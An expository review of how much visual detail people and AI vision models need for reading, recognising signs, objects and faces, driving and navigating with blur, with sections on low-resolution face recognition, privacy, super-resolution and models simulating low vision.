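Recognising a single letter takes less detail than reading fast. People name about 80 per cent of letters correctly at 0.9 cycles per letter and nearly all of them at 1.1. Fast reading probably takes more detail because readers need to recognise several letters at a glance. The visual span, which is the number of letters they can recognise without moving their eyes, also shrank with blur. Detail beyond 1.37 cycles per letter did not increase it, and this limit is almost the same as the one for reading speed.

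These figures are surprisingly low, given that someone with 20/20 acuity can resolve about 6 cycles across a newsprint letter at 40 cm. But people can see patterns that fine only at very high contrast. The coarser patterns that identify letters are easy to see only when print is well above the acuity limit. A camera can record those coarser patterns at nearly full contrast, so it may need less detail than the reader's acuity suggests.

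Legge and Cheung (2004) point out in *Psychophysics of reading* that a limit of 2 cycles per letter corresponds to a grid of about 4 × 4 pixels. They add that large letters can need more than 20 × 20, probably because the edges of the pixels become visible. Ohnishi and Oda (2020) found in *Unresolvable Pixels Contribute to Character Legibility* that people could read letters at lower contrast when the letters were made of more dots. Six dots in each direction should be enough for 1 to 3 cycles per letter, the range usually considered most important for recognising letters. The extra dots helped by strengthening the detail in that range, even though the dots were too small to see.

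Four pixels per letter is therefore close to a minimum, and six is safer. For newsprint at 40 cm, four pixels per x-height means about 1,150 pixels across a 60-degree view, compared with 33 for recognising a sofa from 3 m away. But only the parts of the view that contain text need this much detail. A line of 12 letters is only about 50 pixels wide, so some AI systems work from a coarse image and request a sharper one when they have to read.

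### What magnification can restore

Magnification lets a reader see more cycles per letter without improving their acuity. Legge notes that even people with 20/2000 acuity can read with enough magnification. At 40 cm, the smallest letters they can make out have an x-height of about 58 mm, so only a few letters fit on a screen at once. Legge gives the example of a reader who needs letters 2 degrees tall and at least 12 characters per line and 10 words per screen. For that reader, a phone is too small even at 20 cm, and a tablet works at 20 cm but not at 40 cm.

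If blur is the only problem, large enough print restores normal reading speed. In the typeface study, blurring text to the equivalent of 20/90 raised the critical print size from about logMAR 0 to 0.8, but people still read about 145 words a minute. In Xiong's experiment, simulated acuity had no reliable effect on top reading speed. Reduced contrast sensitivity did lower it, but only by 10 per cent when contrast sensitivity dropped to 0.69.

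Eye disease can cause reading problems that magnification does not fix. Christen and Abegg (2016), in *The Effect of Magnification and Contrast on Reading Performance*, gave 12 people with normal sight three simulated impairments, each set to slow reading equally: blur, shaking text and a blank patch wherever they looked. Magnification helped with all three, but most with blur. People with damage to the centre of the retina never regain normal reading speed through magnification, according to *Evaluation of a gaze-controlled vision enhancement system for reading*. They have to read with peripheral vision, where the visual span is smaller. When Kwon and Legge tested five sighted people with text 10 degrees below the point they were looking at, reading speed levelled off at 1.94 cycles per letter, reaching only about 130 words a minute.

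Low contrast can also limit reading, whatever the size of the letters. Legge reports that people with normal sight can read at full speed with as little as 5 to 10 per cent contrast, while some people with low vision slow down as soon as contrast drops below the maximum. Some of them read 10 to 50 per cent faster with white letters on black, often because a white page scatters more light inside the eye.

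In *How People with Low Vision Achieve Magnification in Digital Reading*, Granquist, Wu and colleagues (2018) ran an online survey of 75 adults with low vision to find out how they magnify text. Participants set up a passage from *Alice in Wonderland* as they normally would for reading, then reported their viewing distance, screen size and the number of characters on a line. The researchers used these reports to calculate letter size.

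Twelve people with normal sight did the same on their own devices. They held phones closer than tablets and sat farthest from computers, but the letters covered about the same visual angle of 0.21 degrees on all three. This is almost exactly the critical print size for normal vision and gives an acuity reserve of about 2.5.

A typical participant with an acuity of logMAR 1.0 moved 2.8 times closer than the sighted group and made the letters 6 times as large. Together, these changes magnify the text about 17 times, to an x-height of 3.5 degrees, well above the 2 degrees that Xiong's formula gives for the reader in the worked example. People may choose extra size for comfort, but the survey's estimates are also noisy because participants reported their own acuities and distances.

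Fifty-four of the 75 participants relied more on larger letters than on moving closer. It is awkward to get close to a laptop screen and hard to focus at short distances. But fewer letters fit on each line when they are larger, and one participant saw only six at a time. The average acuity reserve was 3.97, but 40 participants, who tended to have poorer acuity, had less than the sighted group's average. They may have accepted harder reading to keep more text on the screen or to sit at a comfortable distance. Few participants had macular degeneration, and 77 per cent had a degree, so the survey is weak evidence about most older people with low vision.

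### Signs people can walk up to

Readers can't enlarge a sign on a wall, so its designer determines how close they have to get. US accessibility standards specify the height of the letters, but Arditi (2017), in *Rethinking ADA signage standards for low-vision accessibility*, shows that a sign can meet them and still be hard to read with low vision. If a barrier keeps people about 2.1 m away, the standards allow lowercase letters so small that reading them comfortably requires 20/37 acuity. The contrast rule requires only that the letters be lighter or darker than the background, which allows pale grey on white.

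Arditi proposes specifying the distance from which someone with 20/20 acuity can read a sign in its usual lighting, which also determines how close people with poorer acuity have to get. Arditi's example requires that a 20/20 reader can read the sign from 4 m, so someone with 20/200 acuity should be able to read it from 40 cm. A tester without 4 m of space could stand 40 cm away and look through ten-power binoculars held backwards. Designers could choose any combination of size, typeface, colour and lighting that passes the test.

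Many existing signs might already do so. Arditi calculates that the smallest letters the standards allow suit an acuity of about 20/194 from 40 cm, even in a typeface with small lowercase letters. The same letters suit only 20/37 from 2.1 m, so the second part of the proposal requires signs that give directions to be in predictable places that people can walk up to. Predictable placement would also help people who can't see from a distance where a sign is.

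The test has a weakness, which Arditi partly acknowledges. Standing farther away makes letters look smaller but does not reduce the tester's contrast sensitivity. Very large letters with 5 per cent contrast could pass the test, yet a person with a contrast sensitivity of 1.0, who needs 10 per cent, could not read them from any distance. A minimum contrast requirement would be useful alongside the distance test.

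### Driving with blurred vision

Drivers have only a few seconds to read a sign. If its letters have strokes 2 cm wide, someone with 20/20 acuity can read it from about 69 m, which gives them 5 seconds at 50 km/h. With 20/40 acuity, the usual minimum for an unrestricted licence in the US, they can read it from 34 m and have 2.5 seconds.

Experiments suggest that this standard has more to do with signs and hazards than with steering. In 1998, Higgins, Wood and Tait had young drivers wear blurring lenses on a closed course. The blur made them worse at recognising signs and avoiding hazards, and they drove more slowly. It did not affect how well they steered between cones or judged whether the car would fit through a gap.

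In *Differential Effects of Refractive Blur on Day and Nighttime Driving Performance*, Wood, Collins and colleagues later tested 12 young adults on a 4 km circuit with three strengths of blur. Again, blur impaired most tasks, especially at night, but not judging gaps or staying in lane. It makes sense that drivers could still stay in lane, because a lane 3.5 m wide spans 4 degrees from 50 m away. *Why Do People Drive When They Can't See Clearly* cites other studies in which people steered fairly accurately even with severe blur.

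Pedestrians are large too, but drivers with blurred vision often miss them at night. A person 50 cm wide spans about 29 minutes of arc from 60 m away, which would be visible at 20/200 if only size mattered. The more likely problem is contrast, since blur spreads the light from a dim figure into the dark background. Ophthalmology Times' *Cataracts, blurred vision severely affect driving* describes research by Wood and others in which even moderate blur or cataracts severely reduced how often, and from how far away, drivers recognised pedestrians at night. This was true even of drivers who could pass the vision test for a licence.

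Despite these results, acuity is a poor predictor of who will crash. *Why Do People Drive When They Can't See Clearly* describes the effect of uncorrected vision on crash risk as unknown. It cites a study in which short-sighted drivers had 22 per cent higher odds of being in a crash, with a margin of error from 2 to 38 per cent. If 10 per cent of other drivers crashed, about 12 per cent of short-sighted drivers would. The study's author suspected that their glasses were too weak, but short-sightedness doesn't measure how well someone sees while driving.

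Licensing rules keep many people with the poorest acuity off the road, which probably hides part of any relationship between acuity and crashes. Drivers who know they see badly may also slow down or avoid driving at night, and many crashes have causes unrelated to sight, such as alcohol or inattention.

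## How time, movement and practice make up for lost detail

A driver with poor acuity can partly compensate by slowing down, which gives them longer to read a sign. In most everyday tasks, people can compensate in similar ways by looking for longer, moving closer, taking in more of the scene or relying on what they already know. The acuity a task requires depends on how freely a person can do these things, and several experiments have measured how much they help.

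### Longer looks

In *Compensation for Blur Requires Increase in Field of View and Viewing Time*, Kwon, Liu and Chien measured how long people need to see a blurred picture to recognise it. Seven young adults with normal sight identified single letters, and seven others identified the faces of celebrities they knew. Each picture appeared briefly before a scrambled pattern replaced it, and the viewer then chose from 26 possible answers. The table gives the viewing time people needed to get 80 per cent of answers right.

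| Detail across the letter | Time needed | Detail across the face | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 cycles | 176 ms | 2.4 cycles | 277 ms |
| 1.4 cycles | 98 ms | 3.2 cycles | 104 ms |
| 1.8 cycles | 51 ms | 4.4 cycles | 55 ms |
| 2.2 cycles | 38 ms | 6 cycles | 40 ms |
| 4 cycles | 21 ms | 8 cycles | 45 ms |
| Sharp | 8 ms | Sharp | 29 ms |

The blurriest letters took 21 times as long as sharp ones, and the blurriest faces took about 10 times as long. The figure for faces is very rough because the seven viewers' results varied widely at that level of blur.

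The same results indicate that people need more detail when they have less time to look. They need only 1.2 cycles across a letter shown for 176 milliseconds, but 4 cycles if it is shown for 21 milliseconds. At the same distance, that takes an acuity about 0.5 logMAR better. For faces, shortening the exposure from 277 to 40 milliseconds raises the requirement from 2.4 cycles to 6, or by about 0.4 logMAR. In Wu's survey, a difference of about 0.4 logMAR separates reading the numbers on lift buttons from reading a fast-food menu.

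Even an exposure of 277 milliseconds is only about as long as an ordinary glance, so someone looking at a single face would hardly notice the delay. The delay matters more when things pass quickly or when a person has to check many of them.

One possible reason for the delay is Bloch's law: within limits, a faint flash half as bright is just as visible if it lasts twice as long. Blur reduces the total contrast in a picture, so it might lengthen the necessary exposure in the same way. The researchers plotted contrast energy, a measure of that total, against exposure on logarithmic axes, where the law predicts a slope of -1. The slope was -0.7 for letters, fairly close to the prediction, but only -0.2 for faces. Blurred faces must take longer for some other reason as well, perhaps because viewers have to combine information from a wider area.

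### Seeing more of the object at once

Another of their experiments supports this idea. Eight people looked at letters, and eight others at faces, through a round hole in a grey screen. The hole followed their gaze, and the researchers counted how many places people looked before recognising each picture. The pictures were 4 degrees wide, about as wide as a real face 2.3 m away.

When the hole was big enough to show the whole picture, people usually needed only one look at every level of blur. With a hole 1.2 degrees wide, which showed about a tenth of the picture, they needed about 15 looks to recognise a sharp letter and 48 to recognise one blurred to 1.5 cycles. The gap was even wider for faces. In a version where people moved a smaller hole with a computer mouse, severe blur only doubled the number of looks, so the ratio depends on the method.

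In the published examples, viewers of sharp pictures looked mostly at a few informative places, such as the junctions between a letter's strokes or the eyes and mouth of a face, while viewers of blurred pictures looked all over the image, presumably because they had to work out the overall shape.

Blur and a narrow view therefore make each other worse. This may partly explain why people with low vision began to have trouble walking at much wider fields of view than Pelli's sighted volunteers did, though recognising a letter is very different from avoiding a pole. A narrow field also limits the benefit of moving closer, because less of the object fits into view, as with magnified print.

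### Watching something approach

Moving closer also lets a person see an object change as they approach, which may be one reason why steps were easier to recognise when people walked towards them. In *Critical Viewing Distance for Object Recognition under Degraded Vision*, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this with flat navigation icons, such as "no parking" and "no crossing". Ten people viewed the icons on a screen, with the images filtered to simulate an acuity of logMAR 0.8 and a contrast sensitivity of 0.3. In one condition, each icon grew as if the viewer were approaching it at 0.7 m/s from 7.2 m away, and the viewer stopped it as soon as they recognised it. The researchers used the stopping point to calculate the critical viewing distance, the farthest distance at which a person can still recognise something.

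This distance averaged 2.93 m, and viewers named 96.5 per cent of the icons correctly. At the same distance, they named 65.4 per cent of still icons correctly after a half-second look and 90.6 per cent with no time limit.

Getting from 7.2 m to 2.93 m takes about six seconds, so an approach might help simply by giving the viewer many chances. If each brief look has a probability *p* of success and the looks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* looks succeeds is

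$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 0.654, three looks would succeed 96 per cent of the time, almost exactly the result for the growing icons. But repeated looks at a blurred icon are probably not independent, because whatever makes it ambiguous on the first look is still there on the second. People with unlimited time could look at a still icon far more than three times, yet they got only 90.6 per cent right. During an approach, the earlier looks also come from farther away, where less detail is visible. Jin and colleagues found through modelling that combining the chances from separate brief looks could not account for the benefit.

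Motion parallax can't explain it either, because the icons were flat. Viewers may have followed a dark patch as it grew and worked out which part of the icon it belonged to.

Some of the benefit may also come from letting viewers choose when to stop. Suppose half the icons are recognisable from 4 m and the other half only from 2 m. Someone who stops each moving icon as soon as it becomes clear will stop at 3 m on average and get them all right. The same person will recognise only half of the still icons at 3 m. The researchers chose icons of similar difficulty, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

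Other research suggests that movement helps when vision is blurred. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Motion-Generated Optic Flow Facilitates Perception When Visual Images are Blurry*, found that people could not identify scenes and events from blurred still images but could when there was movement. People did better when there was stronger optic flow (the pattern of movement across the view).

Blur probably does affect people's ability to detect optic flow, although Pan and colleagues argue that it does not. In *Monocular blur impairs heading judgements from optic flow*, Sheppard, Coats and colleagues (2025) showed 52 people three-second videos of travel over textured ground. Blurring one eye made them worse at judging their heading, even though the other eye could see clearly. The mismatch between the eyes may have contributed.

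### Learning from coarse images

Viewers in the study by Pan and colleagues kept the benefit of movement after it stopped. Once they had identified a scene in motion, they could also identify it from the blurred still image they had failed to recognise before. The image had no more detail, but they now knew what it showed.

Knowing the possible answers also helps. Kwon, Liu and Chien found that people could name 80 per cent of faces with only 2.4 cycles across them, equivalent to a picture about five pixels wide. These people had seen all 26 faces beforehand. Sinha and colleagues describe a worse result for pictures seven pixels wide, but those viewers did not know whose faces to expect. The faces and the type of blur also differed between the studies, so prior knowledge may explain only part of the gap.

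People with achromatopsia have had a lifetime of practice with coarse images. In this rare inherited condition, the retina's cones, which provide sharp colour vision in daylight, do not work. People with the condition depend entirely on their rods, which everyone else relies on only in very dim light. Shabat, McKyton and colleagues (2024), in *Intact high-level visual functions in congenital rod-monochromacy*, tested ten people with achromatopsia and ten people of similar age with normal sight. The acuities of those with achromatopsia ranged from 6/60 to 6/100 (20/200 to about 20/330).

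The researchers mainly compared the patients in comfortable light with the sighted group in near darkness, to match the groups' acuity. Participants read seven-word sentences in Hebrew and later picked them out of a longer list. They also judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The groups did not differ reliably in reading speed, memory for the sentences or accuracy with faces.

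The two groups also did not differ reliably when they worked in near darkness, where the patients saw less well than in the light. But the comparison of reading speeds excluded one patient who could not read at all in near darkness.

The faces were about 22 degrees tall, the size of a real face seen from 60 cm away. According to the formula for cycles per face, someone with 6/100 acuity would see about 40 cycles at that size, not far below the 48 or so that people seem to need for strangers' faces. So the patients had nearly enough detail for the task, and the experiment mainly tested whether they had learned to use it.

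The sighted group had learned to read and recognise faces with sharp vision, while the patients had learned with coarse vision. Their similar results suggest that people can acquire these skills without ever seeing a sharp image. But ten people per group are too few to show that the groups performed equally well. The patients had also used coarse vision every day of their lives, while the sighted group had probably seldom tried to read in the dark. That practice should have given the patients an advantage, so never having seen clearly could still have harmed their performance even though the results were similar.

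People who are born blind and gain sight years later also have poor acuity, but they still struggle with faces and other complex images. Shabat and colleagues argue that the cause is a lack of useful vision early in life, since the patients with achromatopsia did well despite poor acuity. They also cite a theory that babies' blurry vision may help them learn faces, because it makes them see the whole face instead of isolated details. Their results are compatible with this theory but do not test it, because the patients did not do reliably better than the sighted group.

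### The cost in attention

Making up for lost detail is harder when a person has other things to do. In *Gaze behavior during navigation with reduced acuity*, Freedman, Achtemeier and colleagues had eight sighted volunteers walk a 23.5 m path around a room while holding a guide chain. In some trials, the volunteers also had to find eight white objects beside the path and read a 15 cm tall letter on each one.

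The walk took 23.9 seconds with clear vision and no letters to read. Blurring the volunteers' vision to logMAR 1.65 added 5.3 seconds, and the letter task added 3.2 seconds. Neither increase was statistically reliable in such a small group. Blur and the letter task together added 15.1 seconds, or 63 per cent. This is nearly twice the sum of their separate effects.

| Group | Letters read correctly | Letters misread | Objects missed |
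|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted, clear vision | 96% | 1% | 3% |
| Sighted, blurred vision | 68% | 11% | 21% |
| Low vision | 64% | 5% | 31% |

The letters were large enough for the volunteers with blurred vision. Their strokes were about 3 cm wide and should have been visible from 2.3 m, and the objects stood no more than 1.5 m from the chain. But with blurred vision, volunteers often had to stop walking and spent about two seconds looking at each object, compared with 0.4 seconds when their vision was clear. Two seconds is also much longer than the 0.176 seconds that people needed for the blurriest letters in Kwon's experiment, where they sat still and knew exactly where the letter would appear.

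The objects were at least 60 cm tall, so size is unlikely to explain why the volunteers missed a fifth of them. Freedman and colleagues found that the volunteers spent the extra time examining objects they had already noticed, not searching for the others. In the low-vision group, visual field loss may have made searching even harder.

Competition for attention may also affect memory for places. Rand, Creem-Regehr and Thompson (2015), in *Spatial learning while navigating with severely degraded viewing*, found that a guide helped volunteers with blurred vision remember a building. Rand's (2014) thesis on these experiments, which has the same title, reports that guidance improved memory only when vision was blurred.

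It is less certain that divided attention caused the poorer memory. In a fifth experiment, volunteers did a listening task as well as the memory task, so the researchers could check whether errors in one predicted errors in the other. The 2015 paper reports that attention explained the link between walking unguided and remembering less. In the thesis, the same type of analysis had not supported this explanation, and Rand suspected a problem with the experiment's design.

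Even mild sight loss may have a similar effect. Mlecko, Sandridge and Burnet (2025), in *Impact of Visual Impairment and Dual Processing on Gait in Older People*, tested 70 people aged 71 to 98. Those with acuity below 20/40 did not differ reliably from the others in walking speed or stride width until they had to name animals while walking. However, the difference in normal walking speed narrowly missed statistical significance, so the extra task may have mattered less than this suggests.

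### Stating what a task requires

The icon experiment's figure of logMAR 0.8 for recognising a "no parking" sign is misleading unless it is given with the sign's size, contrast and viewing distance. Readers also need to know that viewers expected an icon, knew where it would appear, could watch it grow for several seconds, and had nothing else to do. The success rate matters too, because being right 65 per cent of the time may be good enough for choosing a parking space but not for deciding where to cross a road.

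For tasks that involve movement, the statement should also include how much people slowed down and what they failed to notice. A building may still be badly designed if people with blurred vision can read most of the signs they find but walk past a fifth of them. The statement should also say whether the participants had real or simulated low vision.

A fixed camera cannot move closer to something it has recorded too coarsely. Results from brief views of still pictures are therefore a safer guide to the detail it needs, unless objects in the scene move enough for later frames to add information.

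## Whether machines need the same detail as people

The pixel estimates so far are for human viewers. A computer program may need more detail than a person because it has usually learned from sharp photographs. It may also need less, because it can compare a face with thousands of stored faces. Tests of AI models have found both, depending on the task.

### Small print

Reading allows the most direct comparison between people and machines. The smallest letter a person can read is about five times as tall as their MAR, and the pixel formula gives each MAR one pixel. If machines need the same detail as people, they should be able to read letters about 5 pixels tall.

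In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) gave a kind of eye test to seven vision-language models, which are AI models that take pictures and text and reply in text. Each picture showed a random code of five letters and digits, with a red ring around it so that the model did not have to search. In pictures 1,024 pixels wide, each of the seven models could read half the codes when the characters were between 4 and 6 pixels tall, as the formula predicts. Part of the reason may be that a letter E has three horizontal strokes and two gaps, so a picture needs at least five rows of pixels to show them all separately, whether the reader is a person or a machine.

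In larger pictures, the models needed larger letters:

| Model | 1,024 pixels wide | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

The figures are letter heights in pixels of the original picture, with Gemini and GPT at their "high" image settings. The main cause is that the companies running these models shrink large pictures before the models receive them. A photograph 4,000 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees has enough pixels for an acuity of about 20/18, but Claude receives a version 2,212 pixels wide, which is enough for only 20/33. Shrinking is not the only cause, since Qwen needed larger letters even in pictures it received at full size.

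A coarse camera avoids this problem because its pictures are already small. A second experiment by Vohra and Xu is more worrying for such cameras. They asked the models 601 questions about small objects in large photographs. Cutting each photograph into as many as nine tiles raised accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points for the Claude and Gemini models. Claude Sonnet gained 5 points even on photographs it had already received at full size. Tiles also helped in a set of questions where the typical object was 36 pixels across its shorter side. People need only about 20 pixels to recognise most isolated household objects, so these models may need more detail than people to answer questions about an object in a busy scene. But nobody tested people on the same photographs and questions, and a cluttered scene is harder for them too.

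The models also differed in how they responded to missing detail. Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model got right with tiles but wrong with the whole photograph. Claude and Gemini chose "not enough detail to tell" in about half of these cases. Gemini gave a wrong answer with high stated confidence in 43 to 48 per cent of these cases, compared with 5 to 9 per cent for Claude. Two models with the same accuracy could therefore pose very different risks in a device that uses low-resolution images.

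Blur affects machine reading much as it affects human reading. In their typeface study, Legge and colleagues also gave the test sentences to 11 somewhat older models. When text was blurred to the equivalent of 20/90, the smallest print people could read was about five and a half times as large as when it was sharp, and the change was similar for nine of the models. The other two, both versions of Claude, needed unusually large letters even when the text was sharp. *VI-OCR*, an earlier study that used the same method, found that some models read degraded text better than people did and that some had trouble when contrast was very low.

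### Blurred objects

The fullest figures for objects come from Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025), in *LR0.FM*. They tested 66 versions of ten models that match pictures to written labels, using 15 collections of pictures. They shrank each picture, then enlarged it again to the size the model expects. The table gives the average accuracy of one of the models, EVA-B/16:

| Picture size | Accuracy | Share of full-size accuracy |
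|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 28.1% | 40% |
| 32 × 32 | 53.5% | 77% |
| 64 × 64 | 65.2% | 94% |
| 128 × 128 | 68.8% | 99% |
| 224 × 224 | 69.6% | 100% |

In Torralba's experiment, people sorting scenes at 32 × 32 pixels kept more than 90 per cent of their full-size accuracy. This suggests the model needed more pixels than people, perhaps twice as many in each direction. However, Torralba's viewers chose from 15 types of place, while the model sometimes chose from 1,000 labels. Many of its mistakes were reasonable, such as confusing a vulture with a bald eagle, and people would probably make some of them too.

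*Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) made a fairer comparison by using the same photographs for people and models. In an earlier experiment, four people with normal sight had named objects from 16 categories in grey photographs with eight levels of blur. Chen gave photographs from that experiment to 14 vision-language models. Blur reduced the accuracy of every model, and seven of them, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, lost as much accuracy as people did. No model tolerated more blur than people.

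At a blur that Chen equates with a visual acuity of 20/165, people named 59 per cent of the objects and Gemini named 61 per cent. Chen assumed that each photograph covered 3 degrees, so this blur leaves about as much detail as a photograph 22 pixels wide. That is close to the roughly 20 pixels people needed for household objects in the experiments with grids of dots.

The models and the people also tended to fail on the same photographs. Agreement between a model and a person reached 0.35, compared with 0.40 between two people, on a scale where 0 means two viewers' mistakes are unrelated and 1 means they miss exactly the same photographs. But the people saw each photograph for only a fifth of a second. Blurred photographs take longer to recognise, so the people might have beaten the models if they had been given more time.

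Human thresholds are therefore a fairly good guide to how well the best current models name single objects, but a worse guide for older or smaller models. Pathak and colleagues found that larger models usually performed better on tiny pictures, and that the quality of the training pictures mattered more than their number. Models designed for larger input pictures generally did worse.

### Texture and training

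Many networks need sharp pictures because they rely on texture. Researchers test for this reliance with pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) reports that adults score about 0.96 and most networks between 0.2 and 0.4.

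A likely explanation is how networks learn. Training rewards a network for labeling each picture correctly, whatever evidence it uses. In sharp photographs, a small patch of fur or feathers is often enough to identify an animal, so the network can succeed without learning how the parts of the body fit together. Blur removes this fine detail first and leaves the outline, which the network has not learned to use.

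Lu and colleagues tried to change this by training networks on pictures that gradually improved as human sight does. They collected measurements of acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision from birth to the age of 25. The first pictures were blurred, nearly colourless and missing their fainter patterns. In one version, each pass through the training pictures represented two months of life.

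With ordinary training, a standard network had a shape bias of 0.34 and named 63 per cent of sharp test pictures correctly. One version of the new training raised these figures to 0.70 and 65 per cent. A stronger version raised shape bias to 0.90, within the human range, but networks trained with stronger versions generally named fewer sharp pictures correctly. When the researchers blurred pictures of objects and faces, accuracy fell roughly in line with that of 20 people for a network trained this way, but dropped sharply for the ordinary network.

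Contrast mattered more than blur in the training. Pictures that only sharpened with age raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.41, while pictures that changed only in contrast raised it to 0.73. Lu and colleagues suggest that the strongest coarse patterns in a picture mostly show shape, while faint ones mostly show texture. Blur keeps both, but a contrast threshold removes the faint ones. Blur training did help networks with some kinds of blurred pictures, so it may still be useful for a coarse camera. Networks relied less on shape when they saw the same mixture of clear and degraded pictures in random order.

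Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive. Pathak and colleagues instead added a small set of adjustable values to already trained models and trained only those, using pairs of sharp and shrunken pictures. At 16 × 16 pixels, this raised the accuracy of EVA-B/16 from 28.1 to 31.3 per cent and of MetaCLIP from 23.4 to 30.2 per cent. Both models lost a little accuracy on full-size pictures. The modest gains suggest that much of the missing accuracy depends on detail lost in shrinking, although more thorough training might recover more.

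Another problem with very small pictures is that details may not line up with the pixel grid. Ryoo, Rothrock and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy-Preserving Human Activity Recognition from Extreme Low Resolution*, found that a slight camera movement could therefore give two 16 × 12 pictures of the same scene very different pixel values. They made many low-resolution copies of each sharp training video, with slightly different shifts, rotations or scales, so that the network could learn that the different pixel patterns showed the same activity.

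### Strangers' faces

Machines may need much less detail than people to identify a stranger. The usual test is TinyFace, which *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) describes as 169,403 pictures of 5,139 people. The pictures average 20 × 16 pixels and were not shrunk from larger ones, so they have the noise and poor lighting of real low-quality images.

*FaceLiVTv2* (2026) tested four versions of a network small enough for a phone. Given a tiny picture of a face, the network ranks a set of known faces by their similarity to it. The right person came first for 46 to 50 per cent of the pictures. With the smallest and largest versions, the right person was among the first 50 matches for 62 to 65 per cent. Guessing would almost never succeed with so many possible people.

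Nobody appears to have given people the same test, but earlier results suggest they would do badly. People usually need about 48 cycles per face to name or match strangers, which corresponds to a face 96 pixels tall. A face 20 pixels tall contains at most 10. People can recognise friends from that little detail, but they know those faces from personal acquaintance, which the network did not have.

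The scores are only a rough guide to what software can do. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) reports that results from different papers can differ by tens of percentage points because researchers align the faces differently. It also finds that, among networks of similar size, training on low-resolution faces matters more than the network's design. Larger systems can do better, and *FaceMoE* (2026) reports the best results so far on several collections of low-resolution faces, including TinyFace.

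*Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) finds that the error rates of strong face-matching programs level off once the picture is about 112 pixels wide. This is close to the 96 pixels that people need, so people and software may differ mainly in how well they match faces in smaller pictures. People's ability to match strangers seems to drop quickly below that size, while software can still find the right person about half the time with a fifth as many pixels in each direction.

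Software must also fail when an image is small enough. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide identity, describes a 16 × 12 picture of a scene as too coarse for reliable recognition, because a face covers only about 2 × 2 pixels. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB Inputs*, likewise argue that faces covering only a few pixels are difficult for both people and machines to recognize.

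That is plausible when the software has to find a stranger among thousands of people, but less reassuring in a home. Picking one person out of 5,139 takes about 12 bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Telling four family members apart takes only two, so height and hair colour might be enough. If an adult's face is 2 pixels tall, the whole body is about 15 pixels tall, and clothes cover far more of the picture than the face. Tests on cropped faces do not measure what a program could learn from clothes, build or gait.

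An image is therefore not necessarily anonymous just because no human viewer can recognise anyone in it. The better test is whether the best available software can pick the right person from those likely to be there.

### Restoring a face and inventing one

Some programs turn a coarse picture into a sharp one, a process called super-resolution. The result may contain real detail that the program has recovered, or plausible detail that it has made up. Ryoo and colleagues give the standard description of how a coarse picture comes about:

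$$Y_k=D_kH_kF_kX+V_k$$

Here *X* is the sharp scene and *Y_k* is the *k*th coarse frame. *F_k* represents the movement between frames, *H_k* the lens blur, *D_k* the reduction to fewer pixels and *V_k* random noise. Super-resolution estimates *X* from the coarse frames *Y_k*.

One coarse frame does not contain enough information to recover the original sharp face. A grey picture of 16 × 16 pixels contains 256 numbers, while one of 112 × 112 contains 12,544. Many different sharp faces would produce the same 256 numbers, so the program has to choose among them using what it has learned about faces in general. The result may look convincing but show a different person.

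Several frames can provide more detail than one if the scene shifts by a fraction of a pixel between them. In the ideal case, 49 frames with different shifts contain as many measurements as the 112 × 112 picture has pixels. A video camera records 49 frames in about two seconds. In practice, noise, lens blur and changes of expression would limit what a program could recover. Even so, a video can reveal more about a person than any single frame, so testing single frames may underestimate the risk.

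Invented detail can also cause errors in other software. Pathak and colleagues enlarged tiny pictures with five general super-resolution programs, then tested how accurately EVA-B/16 identified what the pictures showed. Accuracy fell from 25 per cent to between 9 and 21 per cent for pictures of 16 × 16 pixels, and from 51 per cent to between 27 and 48 per cent for those of 32 × 32 pixels. The researchers had not trained the super-resolution programs for this task. Huang and colleagues got better results by training enlargement and recognition together.

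However, identifying someone doesn't require restoring their face. A program only has to decide which known person best fits the coarse picture, and several candidates may be easy to rule out even if the missing features can't be recovered. In *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, a strong face-recognition network did better with the original small picture than with a version enhanced by another network. A sharp face generated from one coarse frame is therefore poor evidence of who was there, and the person may still be identifiable even if the generated face is inaccurate.

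### Models that imitate low vision

Since blur affects people and current models similarly, designers might be able to test a sign or a website with a model in place of someone with low vision. The simplest method is to describe the person's vision in words and ask the model to answer as that person would.

In *Not There Yet*, Natalie, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, could answer questions about pictures as people with low vision would. Forty people with low vision described their sight and answered questions about up to 25 pictures each. On average, they got 60 per cent of the questions right. The model gave the same answer as the participant 59 per cent of the time, whether or not its instructions described the participant's sight in detail. A model that answered every question correctly would be expected to match the participants about as often.

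When the researchers told the model to act as a blind person, it answered "I can't tell" to every question, which matched participants' answers 35 per cent of the time. Participants must therefore have given that answer to about a third of the questions, and the hard part of imitating them is predicting which questions those are. Agreement rose to 70 per cent when the instructions included both a description of the participant's sight and that person's answers about one other picture. Neither helped on its own.

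Newer models have the same difficulty. Chen gave the 14 models sharp photographs and told them the viewer's acuity. At a stated acuity of 20/940, the models still named 84 to 98 per cent of the objects, although people shown images with the matching blur could only guess. Measurements inside three of the models showed that the description left the information about the object intact, while real blur removed most of it. *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* (2025) found a similar gap for colour blindness, which models could explain but not reproduce.

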